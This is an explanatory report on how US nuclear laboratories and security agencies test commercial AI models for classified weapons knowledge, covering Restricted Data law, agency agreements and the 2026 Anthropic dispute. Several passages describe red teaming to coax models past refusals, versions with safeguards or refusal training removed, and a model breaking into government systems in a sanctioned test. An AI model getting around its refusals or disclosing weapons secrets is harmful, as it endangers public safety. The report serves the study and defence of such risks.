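# Classified testing of AI models by US nuclear weapons laboratories and security agencies, and its lessons for verification

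## What is secret, who holds it, and why AI companies cannot test for it alone

Since 2024, US government agencies have tested whether commercial AI models can supply knowledge that the government keeps secret, above all how to build nuclear weapons. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which belong to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do what it should not, for example by coaxing it past its refusals. The companies also want to know whether their models can supply weapons knowledge, preferably before they release them.

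Unlike in most safety tests, only someone who knows the secrets can mark the answers, because nobody else can tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one. The questions can also disclose secrets, since asking why a designer would prefer one material to another in a particular part reveals that the choice matters. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, has long treated questions as sensitive. In October 1978 the journalist Howard Morland persuaded Representative Ronald Dellums to send the department a list of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

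### Restricted Data

The government legally restricts classified information to people it has approved. Most of this information is ordinary until an official classifies it under an executive order because its release would damage national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, put nuclear information in a separate category called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

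The words "all data" set no limit on who produced the data or how. Lawyers have therefore read the Act to mean that such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out in a public library, a reading known as the born-secret doctrine. Each item of Restricted Data is also classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure would do.

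In practice, the regulations presume that new information on these subjects is Restricted Data until the Director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The Director must consider, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the system, whether it would help a terrorist or a foreign state build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify the information. If a private party generated it without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision, though not the details, in the Federal Register. This rule for private parties would presumably apply to what a company's AI model writes. It fits awkwardly with the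 born-secret doctrine, because it's unclear whether the Secretary's decision makes the information secret or only confirms that it already was.

The same subject can include both secret and open information. The regulations presume that general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are unclassified, and that details of the critical steps are Restricted Data. The properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are mostly open, while its behaviour under the conditions of a nuclear explosion is presumed secret if the knowledge is mainly useful for weapons. An engineer at an AI company cannot reliably tell whether a model's answer on either subject is secret. The department's classification guides specify in detail what is secret, but agencies must restrict even the unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

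### The Progressive case and what a model writes

The courts have examined the born-secret doctrine once, in United States v. Progressive, and did not settle it. The journalist Morland was writing an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public material, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, interviewed employees and pieced together the basic design of a thermonuclear weapon. In March 1979 the magazine sent a draft to the department, which declared that it contained Restricted Data and went to court to stop publication.

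*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, recounts the government's argument that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", even if the underlying science was public. A physicist for the magazine swore that any competent colleague could derive the content from an encyclopedia article. Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case in full. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a hobbyist who had deduced much about the bomb from public sources, and the government dropped the case as moot. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may treat a private citizen's compilation of public facts as secret.

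While the injunction was in force, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was substantially correct. They argued that nobody could have deduced this from unclassified information. The statements thus confirmed what a reader of Morland's draft would otherwise have had to treat as a guess. Current regulations forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy, or the secret status, of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. A private chatbot transcript may not count as open literature, but the harm would be the same if a weapons designer read one and told the company which paragraphs were right.

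How the case applies to AI models is debatable. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, think a model that writes instructions for a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, and they see a high chance of liability even if the model has only combined public sources. They extend the argument to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The weights themselves might be born secret if they are published and anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the company keeps the weights private and filters what the model writes, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

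A company could argue in its defence that it meant no harm. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who has such information "lawfully or unlawfully", but Zhang and Henderson explain that the crime also requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. They don't find this very reassuring for developers. Judge Warren largely assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" once he had found the article dangerous, and AI companies have published warnings that their own models might come to pose nuclear risks.

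This argument probably overstates the risk of liability, because it rests on an analogy with a single temporary order from a trial court, which binds no other court. The free-speech objection that *The Progressive* raised is also still available. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects text that a language model generates, at least as the product of a tool, but likely does not protect weights. If that is right, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than its output.

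The uncertainty alone is a problem for a company that wants to test its own model. If its staff try to extract a weapon design and succeed, they may have Restricted Data on ordinary office computers. They can't tell whether the design is correct, and the people who could tell them aren't allowed to. If the model fails, the legal problem is smaller, but the staff can't be sure it failed without classified information to check its answers against.

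### The agencies and their clearances

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and counterproliferation, holds the classified information needed to check an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons. Three laboratories do most of its scientific work on weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers the non-nuclear parts that turn an explosive into a usable weapon. OpenAI has arranged for researchers at all three to use its technology in their own work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

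Two other bodies recur in the history of these tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects government systems. Executive orders, rather than the Atomic Energy Act, protect its secrets, such as software flaws and methods of intrusion. Under Executive Order 14409, its Director also decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government had renamed CAISSI by October 2026, is the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has no weapons laboratory, so it needs the Department of Energy for nuclear questions almost as much as the companies do.

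Access to Restricted Data requires an L or Q clearance from the Department of Energy, and scientists who design weapons hold the Q. An AI company can have some of its staff cleared. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises to provide the military with cleared engineers and to have cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". But a cleared researcher who learns in a classified environment (rooms and computers approved for secret information) that a model has given a correct and dangerous answer cannot simply tell uncleared colleagues what to fix. The lawyers for *The Progressive* had the same problem in 1979, when they obtained Q clearances to take part in the closed hearing and then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

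### What a company can test by itself

Companies do test their models' nuclear knowledge without the government, and OpenAI has given the most candid description of those tests' limits. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in February 2025, describes two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering with an emphasis on nonproliferation, including enrichment, reactor physics and weapons design. The second has 87 harder questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge, on topics such as evading radiation detectors and building improvised devices.

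OpenAI states that it neither used nor accessed classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It says a comprehensive evaluation will require collaboration with the Department of Energy. With the same caveat, it judged from unclassified evidence that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

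A low score on unclassified questions is still informative, because a model that fails undergraduate nuclear engineering is unlikely to be able to provide a warhead design. But OpenAI's best system at the time, a research agent called deep research, scored 77% on the first set and 74% on the second. Once a model answers three-quarters of the public questions correctly, the result no longer rules much out, and learning more requires classified questions that the company is not allowed to write.

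The missing knowledge may matter little for a lone amateur, who would still need fissile material. OpenAI points out that this material is tightly controlled, that enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive and hard to hide, and that nobody gets a weapon without them. Zhang and Henderson end with a similar doubt. They recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information (the government classified his work), and they ask whether governance should concentrate less on information and more on what people do with it. These arguments are weaker for a state that already has material but lacks design experience, and under the classification rules, help to foreign weapons programmes counts as a harm in its own right. To show that the missing knowledge is unimportant, someone with a clearance would still have to compare the model's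 answers with it.

Documents from 2026 do not suggest that OpenAI can now test fully for nuclear risk by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's dangerous capabilities as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, but gives no rating for nuclear capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed nuclear and radiological risk as a "research category", meaning an area that could pose severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, and for which it was still developing threat models and evaluations. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and elsewhere, includes nuclear among the key risks that the company assesses. OpenAI has thus taken on assessing a risk that, by its own account, it cannot fully test without the government.

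Anthropic, by contrast, has worked with NNSA on such tests since April 2024. It gives much the same reason, that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". NNSA agrees. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at NNSA, described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for this work.

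### Two sets of secrets

The company has secrets of its own, so it can't simply hand its model to the government for testing, even if only the government can judge the results. Below, the inspector is the party that tests, and the host is the party whose model (or, in arms control, whose weapon) is tested. Two-sided secrecy means that each holds information the other must not learn.

| Holder | Secret | What a careless test could reveal |
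|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Questions | Which facts and steps the government thinks important |
| Inspector | Correct answers | The secret itself, or confirmation of somebody's guess |
| Inspector | Gaps in its knowledge | Problems that its own experts cannot judge |
| Inspector | List of worries | Which routes to a weapon it watches, and by omission which it does not |
| Host | Weights | The entire model, to anyone who copies the file |
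| Host | Methods | How the company trains the model and its refusals, which helps rivals and attackers |
| Host | Unreleased models | Capabilities and plans that competitors have not seen |
| Host | User data | Private conversations, if the inspector asks for real traffic |

Gaps in a laboratory's knowledge are the easiest of these secrets to overlook. A laboratory that asks a model about an unsolved problem discloses that the problem is unsolved. A capable model might also return something the laboratory did not know. The inspector would then have learned from the host, and neither side has a rule for who owns the result. Zhang and Henderson also note that when AI systems doing research on their own reconstruct nuclear secrets along the way, it is unclear at what point the synthesis becomes classified.

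The host guards the model's weights most closely, because a copy cannot be recalled. OpenAI now encrypts the saved versions of Astra and has tightened access to them even within the company. An inspector that wants to run the model in its own sealed rooms is asking the host to hand over those weights.

Testing the public version through the ordinary interface avoids that request, but it may measure the model's refusals rather than its knowledge. Models are trained to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. In a biology example from the Astra card, the model scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success. To find out which score is closer to what the model knows, an inspector needs a version that does not refuse, or detailed help in getting around the refusals,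 and either is more sensitive than the public version.

User data raises a different difficulty because the host is protecting third parties. Anthropic says that in its work with NNSA, the agency had to keep certain information classified and the company had to protect its users' data.

The inspector is in a stronger legal position than the host. The Atomic Energy Act protects the inspector's nuclear secrets with criminal penalties and limits what the United States may share with other states. The host relies mostly on contracts and commercial law to protect its secrets. On Zhang and Henderson's reading of the Act, the inspector's government can also subpoena a developer if it suspects that the developer's model discloses nuclear information. A US company that lets NNSA test its model is trusting an institution that already has power over it, and the company can go to US courts if something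 goes wrong.

A test also produces a new secret: its result. If the public learned that a model correctly answers a certain class of weapons question, a would-be proliferator would know which model to ask and could trust its answers. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic, citing the sensitivity of the work, had not disclosed what NNSA's testers found.

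## Agreements between AI companies and US agencies, 2024 to 2026

US agencies test commercial AI models mostly by agreement with the companies that own them. Anthropic and NNSA began a voluntary arrangement in April 2024. Later that year President Biden ordered several agencies to offer more such tests, but both he and the Trump administration have left companies free to decline. The terms therefore depend on what a company will hand over and what an agency can offer in return. Either side can also end the arrangement. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology.

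### Anthropic and NNSA

Anthropic first disclosed its work with NNSA in November 2024, seven months after it began. Axios reported that NNSA's experts started by testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet to develop nuclear weapons. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 let them test a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

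Anthropic got Claude into that environment through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The tests ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, on servers that the Department of Energy already had, according to a summary of WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Using an existing partnership and existing servers presumably saved a good deal of time. When Anthropic described the work in August 2025, it did not say whether NNSA had received a version of Claude that refused less than the public one, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA mainly tested what Claude knew or how well it refused.

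Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so for at least part of the pilot NNSA was testing a model that the public could already use. Testing after release can show what the public could get from a model and guide the safeguards on the next one, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke to Axios, described the agency as supporting the evaluation of AI models and did not claim any power to license or delay them.

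NNSA and Anthropic did not exchange classified information or user data, but after a year of red teaming NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns nuclear weapons development. The list was written so that Anthropic staff without security clearances could read it and build a filter. Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings from the public, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it made a narrower offer to the rest of the industry, to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with NNSA. A competitor could use such a blueprint to copy the filter without learning how much Claude could reveal about nuclear weapons.

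Anthropic added that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations but did not name the models. The latest model Axios named is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Six months into the pilot, Biden made classified testing a standing task for the government. On 24 October, he issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. It put CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in charge of unclassified testing of models before their release, covering areas that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of models to act on their own. Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy instead, and classified cyber tests to the NSA.

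| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks | February 2025 |
| Energy Department, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk | February 2025 |
| CAISI | Try to test at least two frontier models before release | April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete the first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | April 2025 |
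| Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | July 2025 |
| Energy Department | Report to the President on its nuclear evaluations, then at least yearly | July 2025 |

The nuclear tests could use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Biden asked for automated tests that the department would update regularly, and for an interface through which human red teamers could question a model. He also asked for "technical and legal tooling" to move models quickly and securely into the department's facilities. The tooling was to cover the government's own models, companies' private ones and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

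NNSA was to test models without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Fine-tuning can remove refusals and bring out knowledge that the ordinary version doesn't show, so testing a fine-tuned model gives a better idea of what a determined thief could do with the weights. Fine-tuning also demands much more of the host, because whoever does it needs either the weights or a company that will train the model on request. The company's uncleared staff can't do the training if the examples are secret. If NNSA fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data, it probably could not return that copy to its owner, because the copy might reproduce the data.

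The department had to finish its initial evaluation of a model within 30 days, counted from when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". The limit therefore excluded the time needed to negotiate with the company and to move the model into a classified environment, which may well be the slowest steps.

Biden also required agencies to share their results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as the protections for classified information allowed. If an agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would be the main channel for telling the developer. In practice NNSA also dealt with Anthropic directly, at least when it handed over the risk indicators. The yearly nuclear report went to the President. It summarized each evaluation and recommended whether to take corrective action, which could include steps to prevent the disclosure of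 Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden did not order the department to publish any of this.

For the chemical and biological tests, Biden also told the agencies to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for the development of offensive weapons. A foreign government that learned of a secret American programme to test how well an AI model could design a pathogen might reasonably question the programme's purpose. This concern is weaker for nuclear evaluations because the United States openly has nuclear weapons.

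All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office in January 2025, but his memorandum stayed in force until June 2026. That month, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" it and the guidance that agencies had issued under it.

Trump's memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. The published text contains no order to test models for nuclear knowledge and does not mention Restricted Data or CAISI. Trump told the Secretary of Energy, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI technology from theft and attack. He told the NSA's Director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, at the appropriate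 classification level. He also asked for a plan for an AI test range and, within 90 days, a classified annex, which could contain nuclear instructions missing from the public text.

As far as the published documents show, Biden's deadlines, the 30-day limit and the yearly nuclear report no longer apply. The repeal probably didn't take away NNSA's ability to test models, because NNSA had started testing Claude six months before Biden told it to. But it has lost a presidential order it could cite when asking for money, staff or a company's cooperation.

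### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, before the memorandum. The companies agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before public release. The agreements gave CAISI the early access that NNSA apparently lacked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they did not give it NNSA's nuclear expertise.

In November 2024 CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, to draw on other agencies' expertise. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department with the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new tests together and to carry out joint risk assessments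 and red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

One of the ten laboratories is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which is not one of the three weapons laboratories. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist who represents PNNL on the taskforce, said in a PNNL announcement (2024) that members could evaluate models before deployment and help determine the risks those models pose to the public. Agencies use the taskforce to work together, but it has no agreement of its own with any company. Its members get access to companies' models through CAISI or through arrangements like NNSA's.

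These arrangements survived the change of administration with some revisions, though it was unclear whether they would when Axios described them in November 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI then renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit his instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

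In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover joint research and testing before and after release, and they support testing in classified environments. CAISI said that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

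Companies make versions of their models with fewer safeguards for their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes "helpful-only" versions, from which the company had removed safeguards and the training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic tested these alongside the normal versions and counted the highest score any of them achieved. The card also lists red teaming with CAISI among the model's biological tests. A company that already makes such a version can lend it to a government tester with little extra work, though both sides have to guard it more closely than the public model.

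Classified knowledge can also help a company assess non-nuclear risks. In the same card, Anthropic explains that it could not rule out severe biological risk from Claude Opus 4.5 as clearly as it would have liked. The relevant threshold covers help to a state that already has a moderately capable bioweapons programme. Anthropic had only a limited understanding of which states these are and what they can do, "partly because of information access restrictions". An intelligence analyst with access to secret reports on foreign programmes could improve that understanding, and the agreements with CAISI allow such people to take part.

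CAISI's announcement gives less detail about secrecy. It mentions information-sharing and voluntary product improvements but includes no terms for protecting the companies' models or the government's questions. Some of the models that CAISI tested remained unreleased, so it must at least have agreed to keep information about those confidential.

CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The figure includes no breakdown by company, subject or classification, so anywhere from none to most of the evaluations could have been classified. An agreement that "supports" classified testing permits it, which is weaker evidence than a report that it took place. Outsiders will find it hard to learn more. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a test took place under Executive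 Order 14409, which in June 2026 created a separate voluntary review before release.

There is much less public information about testing other companies' models for nuclear knowledge than about testing Anthropic's. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would need the Energy Department for a comprehensive evaluation, which suggests that the two had no arrangement for one yet. CAISI's announcement doesn't mention testing any model's nuclear knowledge, and it doesn't name Meta among the companies. The press coverage of NNSA's work with Anthropic doesn't document a test by NNSA or a weapons laboratory of a model from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Such tests may still have happened. Anthropic and NNSA worked together for seven months before they told the public, and the TRAINS taskforce lets the Energy Department's experts join CAISI's tests of other companies' models.

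### Testing a model and using one

Most of the AI models that weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have on their machines are there to do work rather than to be tested, so including them all would overcount classified tests. For example, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to place one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, as Engadget reported. Researchers at the three weapons laboratories were to use the model to protect the power grid, study disease and basic physics, and support a programme on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

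OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on safety. This provides some oversight, and a physicist who works with the model every day may well notice if its answers contain information they shouldn't. But an evaluation requires someone to choose the questions and the scoring method beforehand, and to record the results so that the next model can be compared with this one. OpenAI did not describe such an evaluation for Venado.

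In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to apply their models to military tasks. An agency that buys a model normally tests it first, mostly to see whether it is reliable and useful for the job. Biden's 2024 memorandum kept such testing separate from safety testing, leaving each agency to judge models for its own use and putting that work outside CAISI's responsibilities.

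The distinction between testing a model and using it can blur when one classified system serves both purposes. Anthropic describes its partnership with NNSA as an assessment of nuclear proliferation risks, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Both descriptions could be accurate, because once a model is running on approved computers, cleared staff can both test it and use it for their own work. This makes testing easier, since the hard steps of moving the model and approving the computers are already done, but a dispute over how the model is used can also end the testing.

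### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop those limits.

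On 27 February 2026, about an hour before a deadline Hegseth had set, Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this penalty for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March, and Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the designation took effect immediately.

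The orders were broad enough to cover nuclear testing, though none of this was about it. Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would include Amazon, which sells computing to the military and supplied the cloud in which NNSA tested Claude. On 2 March, *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

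A few days later, an NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not distinguish between using Claude for the department's work and testing it for dangerous knowledge.

An agency that stops using a model because it distrusts the supplier removes whatever risk the supplier posed to its own systems. If it stops testing the model, the public can still ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the government knows less about the answers. NNSA could still put unclassified questions to the public version, as any customer can, but its staff can't type Restricted Data into a commercial website.

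The intelligence agencies kept some access to Anthropic's models. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The reason was that the agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's new model, Mythos, also ran on older chips.

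In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems. The model found some within hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that it had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems in hours. The official's claim is weaker, because the model could have found flaws without exploiting them. In both accounts the agencies were using Mythos to test their own computers. They no doubt learned something about its abilities, but the exercise did not concern its knowledge of nuclear weapons.

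Even the NSA's access remained uncertain. That same month the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 because of limits the White House had imposed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

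The Energy Department's March 2026 statement leaves unclear whether NNSA kept testing Claude. The six months Trump had allowed ran out at the end of August, and without an exception the tests would have had to stop by then. His June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that have repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policy, though it names no company. But an agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements." The Secretary of Energy could presumably have used such a waiver to keep the nuclear tests going. He would have had to report it in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require public disclosure.

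## Running a test inside a classified environment

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented classified test of a commercial model, but public accounts cover only some of its steps. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit over the government's orders against it, repeats the company's claim that it was the first to put a frontier model through such a test. Anthropic made the claim in a case where the Energy Department is a defendant and could dispute it.

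Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the questions, the number of trials, the scoring, or how NNSA knew which version of Claude it had. Outsiders have to infer these details from what such a test requires.

### Moving the model to the secrets

To test a model, NNSA had to either send its questions to the company's servers or have the model installed on the computers that already held the questions. It could not send the questions out, because AI companies commonly keep records of what customers type and use filters to flag conversations about weapons for staff to review. Such a filter should flag NNSA's questions, so better safety monitoring would make it more likely that the company's uncleared employees read Restricted Data.

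Anthropic and NNSA moved the model into the classified environment instead, which is also easier under the usual rules for classified networks. An unclassified file can enter after security checks, but anything that leaves must be reviewed for secrets. Neither party has described the transfer. Most likely Anthropic provided an encrypted copy of the weights and the software to run them, Amazon helped install both in the Top Secret cloud, and NNSA staff typed their questions on approved computers. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the questions would have remained only in the system's records and temporary memory, inside the classified environment.

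Amazon was a third organisation in the chain of custody. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly attributes Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon to a partnership that the intelligence agencies formed with Amazon in 2013. Amazon then built the secure computing infrastructure that holds the agencies' classified and top secret data. It has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. NNSA could trust Amazon with secrets because the government already did, and Anthropic could trust it with model weights because the two were already business partners. Few pairs of inspector and host will have an intermediary that both already trust.

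An agency can also run the model on a machine that it owns. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Venado runs the model for research rather than testing, but it could presumably host a test too. The laboratory had previously worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of an earlier model, o1, but the laboratory didn't say in its announcement whether that work used classified material.

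| Where the model runs | Who could see the questions and answers | Who could reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own server | The company's staff, through its records and filters | Only the company |
| A government-approved cloud, as with Claude and NNSA | The agency, and possibly the cloud company's cleared staff | The cloud company, and possibly the agency, depending on the contract and encryption |
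| A government-owned machine, as with o3 on Venado | The agency and other cleared users it admits | The agency, unless technical protections prevent copying |

Much of the table is inference, particularly the last column. A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights in its memory to run the model, so whoever fully controls the computer can in principle copy them. An ordinary user can't, because they only type questions and get text back. NNSA's testers may have had no more access to Claude's weights than a member of the public has. That depends on who administered the machines, which neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said.

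A company could also build a classified environment on its own premises, so that government experts bring their questions there and the model's weights never leave the building. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported, though he was talking about evaluation in general. For nuclear questions, the government would have to approve the rooms, the computers and everyone who maintained them, and the company's own engineers might then be unable to service the machines.

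Some critics object to bringing AI companies and nuclear secrets together at all. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), co-written by the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories would require them to give OpenAI nuclear secrets, either as training data or as inputs. This claim is too strong for inputs on an isolated government machine. What a Los Alamos physicist types into Venado stays on the laboratory's network, and OpenAI doesn't receive it unless one of its cleared employees reads it there. The objection is more persuasive for companies that run the cloud themselves, and for training, because a model can absorb secrets from its training data into its weights.

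### What the company risks

A company that sends its weights elsewhere loses control over how people use them. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* also reports the company saying that it can't manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government accused it of interfering in how the military used its technology. But the claim is plausible for any isolated network, including the one NNSA used. If it holds there, Anthropic had no technical way to confirm that NNSA used Claude only for testing, and had to rely on their agreement.

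The dispute of February 2026 gave companies a reason to care about this. According to Anthropic's complaint, a senior Pentagon official said that if the company did not accept the military's terms, the Secretary would compel it to let the Pentagon use its models by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. An agency that already has a working copy needs less cooperation from the company, at least until the copy is obsolete. A company's lawyers would have to consider that threat before the company lent a model to another part of the government, even for nuclear testing.

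The other risk is theft, and the classified copy may be safer from it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify it. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop capable states. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reads the same report more harshly and puts both companies below level 3. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also describes their protection against state-backed hackers as insufficient.

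If the Financial Times is right, a foreign intelligence service trying to steal Claude would probably have a better chance attacking Anthropic than Amazon's Top Secret cloud. An extra copy still adds some risk, because a thief needs to steal only one.

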